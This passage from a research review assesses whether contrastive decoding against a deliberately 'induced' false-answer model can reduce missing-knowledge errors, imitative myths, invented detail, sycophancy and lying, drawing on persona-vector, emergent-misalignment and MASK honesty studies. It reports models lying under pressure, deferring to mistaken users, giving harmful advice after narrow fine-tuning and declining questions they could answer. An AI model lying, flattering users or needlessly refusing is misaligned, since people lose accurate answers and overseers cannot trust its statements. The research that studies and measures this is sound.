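A model can state a falsehood because it lacks the fact, repeats a myth, fills a gap with invented detail, agrees with a mistaken user, or lies. Contrast with an induced model should work better on some of these than on others, because it can make a true answer outrank a false one only if the main model already gives the true answer a fair probability and the induced model favours the false answer more strongly than the main model does. The table applies these two conditions to each case. All of its entries are predictions, some with much more evidence than others.

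| Kind | What the main model has | What an induced model would add | What contrast should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Nothing that favours the true answer | More confidence in guesses | Swap one guess for another, or make the model decline |
| Imitative falsehood | Often both the truth and the myth | A stronger preference for the myth | Promote the truth |
| Careless invention | Some facts, and plausible filler | More filler | Remove some invented details, and perhaps some true ones |
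| Agreement with a user's error | The true answer, if nobody suggests another | More deference | Promote the model's own answer, even when the user is right |
| Lying | The answer it represents as true | More readiness to lie in the same situation | Promote that answer, unless the lie is already nearly certain |

### Missing knowledge and careless invention

Zhang and colleagues mention missing knowledge as a possible cause of hallucination, but ICD doesn't supply any. The best it can do is make the model decline. Suppose somebody asks for the birth month of a person about whom the main model has no information. It gives each month a probability of about 0.079, and gives 0.05 to "I", the start of "I'm not certain". An induced model trained on confident false answers gives each month 0.083 and "I" only 0.004. At β = 2, "I" scores 0.63 and each month scores 0.08, so the model declines instead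 of guessing. (These numbers are invented.)

The same penalty can make a model decline to answer even when it has the answer. If the main model gives the right month 0.40 and the induced model gives it 0.30, that month scores 0.53, still below the score for "I". A plausibility filter of 0.1 doesn't prevent this, because "I" passes it.

The evidence that ICD makes models decline to answer is weak. It reduced the share of people for whom Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a biography by only 1.4 percentage points. The paired prompts used by Lv and colleagues did make their model decline more often, and it was sometimes right to do so.

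Careless invention is a better target because the model usually has some information about its subject. If the model slightly favors the right birth year, contrast can strengthen that preference. It can also remove a childhood nickname that the model has no basis for. ICD's results on biographies fit this prediction, but the share of unsupported claims fell only from 36.2% to 33.7%.

### Imitative falsehoods and the persona account

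Contrast works best on imitative falsehoods, because a model trained on a myth has often been trained on the correction too. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, by Joshi, Rando and colleagues, explains how a model might become more or less truthful overall. Reliable sources in the training text tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them into one persona. When the context suggests that such a source is speaking, the model gives the answer a reliable source would give, even on a topic where nothing marked that answer as true.

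To test this, they fine-tuned one version of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model based on LLaMA, on true answers to 80% of TruthfulQA's questions, and another version on false answers. They tested both on the other 164 questions, which concern unrelated facts, so the models shouldn't have learned the test answers from the training answers. As controls, they trained on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and from MS MARCO, another question-answering collection. They also used 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The researchers themselves were the human raters.

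| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | Other misconceptions, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

On TruthfulQA, truthfulness shifted substantially in both directions. On the other misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness by only 5 points, within the margin of error of about 10, while training on false answers lowered it by 23.5. This asymmetry supports ICD's premise that making a model less factual is easier than making it more factual. It also suggests that some of the gain on TruthfulQA came from patterns specific to that benchmark, such as how often "no" is the right answer.

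The TriviaQA row is surprising because training on correct trivia answers made the model less truthful about misconceptions. A model trained this way might serve as a mild induced model, which could help explain why DHI kept most of its gain without the training loss meant to make its induced model avoid the truth.

A second experiment used small models trained from scratch on arithmetic equations written by invented speakers. Each equation used an invented operator with a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. When some speakers were truthful about every operator, the models extended a new speaker's truthfulness to an operator they had never seen that speaker use. They showed no such clear pattern when each speaker was truthful about different operators.

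Simple classifiers recovered both the true and the false answer from the activations of a model trained with truthful speakers. Their accuracy was 79% to 100%, compared with 24% to 48% for an unrelated answer. The researchers infer that the model computes both answers and then outputs one depending on the speaker. If large models do the same with myths, they already compute the true answer, and contrast could promote it.

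Their account covers only falsehoods that occur in the training text and explicitly excludes details that a model makes up. It therefore gives a much stronger reason to expect contrast to help on TruthfulQA than on biographies, and ICD's gains were much larger on TruthfulQA.

### What training on falsehoods teaches

Fine-tuning on false answers could give a model false beliefs or teach it a habit of asserting falsehoods. The difference matters because a false belief about where a conference takes place does not help ICD on a question about mirrors, whereas a habit can carry over to any question.

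Recent evidence mostly suggests that fine-tuning a model on wrong answers gives it a habit of writing them. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. One of the mildest errors puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. On new questions, the tuned models wrote answers about as wrong as those they had learned, but they still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. A classifier applied to the models' activations gave a more mixed result, because it was less able to distinguish the learned kind of falsehood from the truth.

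A habit of asserting falsehoods is enough for contrast to work, because *q* is the probability that the induced model asserts something, whatever it represents as true. But the question format may matter. An induced model that favours a falsehood when writing freely might favour the truth when choosing between options, and subtracting its predictions would then penalise true answers on multiple-choice questions. The TruthfulQA scoring in the ICD paper partly avoids this problem because the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

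With a habit, as with the prompts to lie described earlier, the subtraction can protect a myth that the induced model represents as true.

The training also changed more than factual answers. When models were trained on incorrect mathematics, the share of their answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned, such as harmful advice, rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. ICD's data is probably near the mild end, because ChatGPT kept the false answers plausible. Absurd falsehoods would make the induced model less useful for contrast, because the main model would rarely make the same errors and the subtraction would amplify the other changes.

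The source of false training text seems to affect whether a model learns to treat it as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model false versions of 12 facts. The training answers came either from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, or from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed these prompts before training. The story-based answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and more often led the model to represent the falsehood as true.

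An induced model trained on the story version might make errors that look more like sincere mistakes and so better match the main model's own errors. Or it might make errors only about the facts it had learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether a model uses the false fact in related reasoning, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it the same way as genuine knowledge. These three tests could distinguish the two outcomes.

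Two other studies suggest that narrow training brings out a character the model already had. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields. ICD lacks this comparison, which shows that incorrect content can change a model in ways that the format alone doesn't. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before the narrow training. Removing them throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without this training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Both studies measured misalignment, not factual errors, so they support the persona account only indirectly.

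### Several traits under one method

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is the direction in which a model's activations differ between when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. The approach is the same for malice, sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source*, for example, uses the same kind of paired prompts for all three.

Contrast can only combine two finished sets of token probabilities. Subtracting a persona vector is a similar method, but it changes the model's activations. The later layers then compute with the altered activations, so an answer that originally had almost no probability can become likely.

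Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, compared sycophancy and hallucination, but not malice, on three models. Subtracting the vectors while the original models generated text reduced both traits from 4–34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when reducing hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40%. They didn't measure how this subtraction affected general ability.

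They did measure it for preventative steering, which adds the vector while a model trains on examples of the trait and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the training should build less of it into the weights. Without steering, the training raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. The table shows what remained at the strongest setting.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
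|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Hallucination was harder to suppress in two of the three models. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so the loss of general ability was small.

After training on the hallucination examples, Qwen2.5-14B also complied with 91.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Preventative steering cut this to 6.3%, a much bigger change than it made to hallucination. An induced model trained to hallucinate may likewise become more willing to answer harmful requests. If so, subtracting it would make the main model refuse more often. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

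### Agreement with a user's error

A model that gives in to a mistaken user would often have answered correctly without the user's suggestion. The natural model to subtract is one that defers to users even more. Shangguan and colleagues instead subtracted the same model's predictions for the misleading question. This helped on TruthfulQA, but on reviews it added little to a neutral rewording.

A comparison with ordinary contrastive decoding shows why the subtracted model needs this particular fault. When the question contained three invented details, Llama-2-13B-Chat classified 51.45% of Yelp reviews correctly. Contrasting it with the 7B model raised accuracy only to 51.80%. The same details mislead both models, so the difference between them does little to correct the error.

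ICD's induced model may be more sycophantic than the main one, even though the false question-answer pairs used to train it contain no insistent users. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct or badly wrong answers in three fields and measured sycophancy, among other forms of deception. The sycophancy rate was 12.5% after training on normal code and 34.9% after training on insecure code. For mathematics it was 16.3% with correct answers and 32.6% with wrong ones, and for medical advice 14.0% and 25.6%. The percentages imply only about 40 test cases each, but the rate was higher after training on wrong answers in all three fields. ICD might therefore reduce sycophancy somewhat without any special training data.

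Steering a model towards a general role can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) did this with activation vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector on a Gemma model and 98% as much on a Qwen model. They caused no errors on 16 factual checks, but that is too few to rule out the risk that the model will reject what users say when they are right.

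### Lying under pressure

TruthfulQA can't show whether contrast reduces lying, because it compares a model's answers with the facts rather than with what the model represents as true. Ren and colleagues designed MASK to distinguish lying from factual error. For each of 1,500 scenarios, they ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. Another model extracts the claim from each response.

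Accuracy is whether a model's beliefs match the facts, and honesty is whether its statements match its beliefs. A model that believes a myth and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. In early 2025, the share of scenarios in which models lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

None of the main papers on contrast with an induced model tests it on lying under pressure. The studies that use MASK evaluate prompts, fine-tuning or changes to activations instead. We can therefore only predict whether contrast would help.

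Contrast could work if the induced model gives lies a higher probability than the main model does in the same situation. Suppose the main model gives a lie a probability of 0.80 and the truth 0.20, while the induced model gives them 0.95 and 0.05 (these numbers are again invented). The truth then scores higher than the lie, by 4 to 0.84 at β = 1 and by 0.80 to 0.67 at β = 2. But if the pressure has raised the main model's probability for the lie to 0.95 and left 0.05 for the truth, a filter of 0.1 excludes the truth, and contrast cannot restore it.

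There is some evidence that training on wrong answers can make a model less honest, as this use of contrast would require. Hu and colleagues compared models trained on wrong answers with models trained on correct ones. On one part of MASK, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. On a part about disinformation, the score was 36.8 after training on insecure code and 71.2 after training on normal code, although wrong mathematics didn't lower honesty there.

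Very little false data may be enough to make a model dishonest. When wrong medical answers made up 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by a quarter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports substantial dishonesty with 1% to 5% false data. But on a separate test of deception, Llama-3.1-8B trained on up to 20% wrong data did about as well as the version trained on none, or slightly better.

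A general push towards honesty, applied through activation steering, can reduce lying. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the push smoothly over a model's layers. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, applied it only at tokens where the activations looked dishonest. The table gives MASK honesty scores, which aren't comparable between the two papers.

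| Model | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Góral and colleagues | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | Góral and colleagues | 18.9 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Herbster and colleagues | 53.6 | 81.2 |
| The same, after training on risky financial advice | Herbster and colleagues | 46.2 | 79.4 |

The method behind the last two rows lowered Llama's general ability. A gentler version preserved more of that ability and still reached 75.5 on the unaltered model. In the last row, the direction came from the model before its harmful training but still worked afterwards, so the difference between honest and dishonest behaviour seems fairly stable. This is encouraging for contrast too.

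Other results favour simpler methods. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied five settings in which Claude models lie. Training on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding honesty prompts raised it to 65%. Steering did worse than simple prompting or fine-tuning. Any test of contrast should include an honesty prompt as a baseline, especially since Ren and colleagues found that such a prompt raised Llama-2-7B's score by 12.2 points. It should also report evasive answers separately, because MASK doesn't count them as lies, so contrast could raise the score just by making the model evasive.

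ICD might worsen one kind of dishonesty already present in some models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models that often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. Letting the models continue plain text, without the chat format, was among the most reliable ways to elicit true answers, though no method eliminated all the false ones. This suggests that the censorship comes largely from the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

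In its main experiment, ICD subtracts a model built from the base version, so it could amplify the censorship on these subjects. A better contrast would take *p* from the model continuing plain text and *q* from the same model answering in its chat format.
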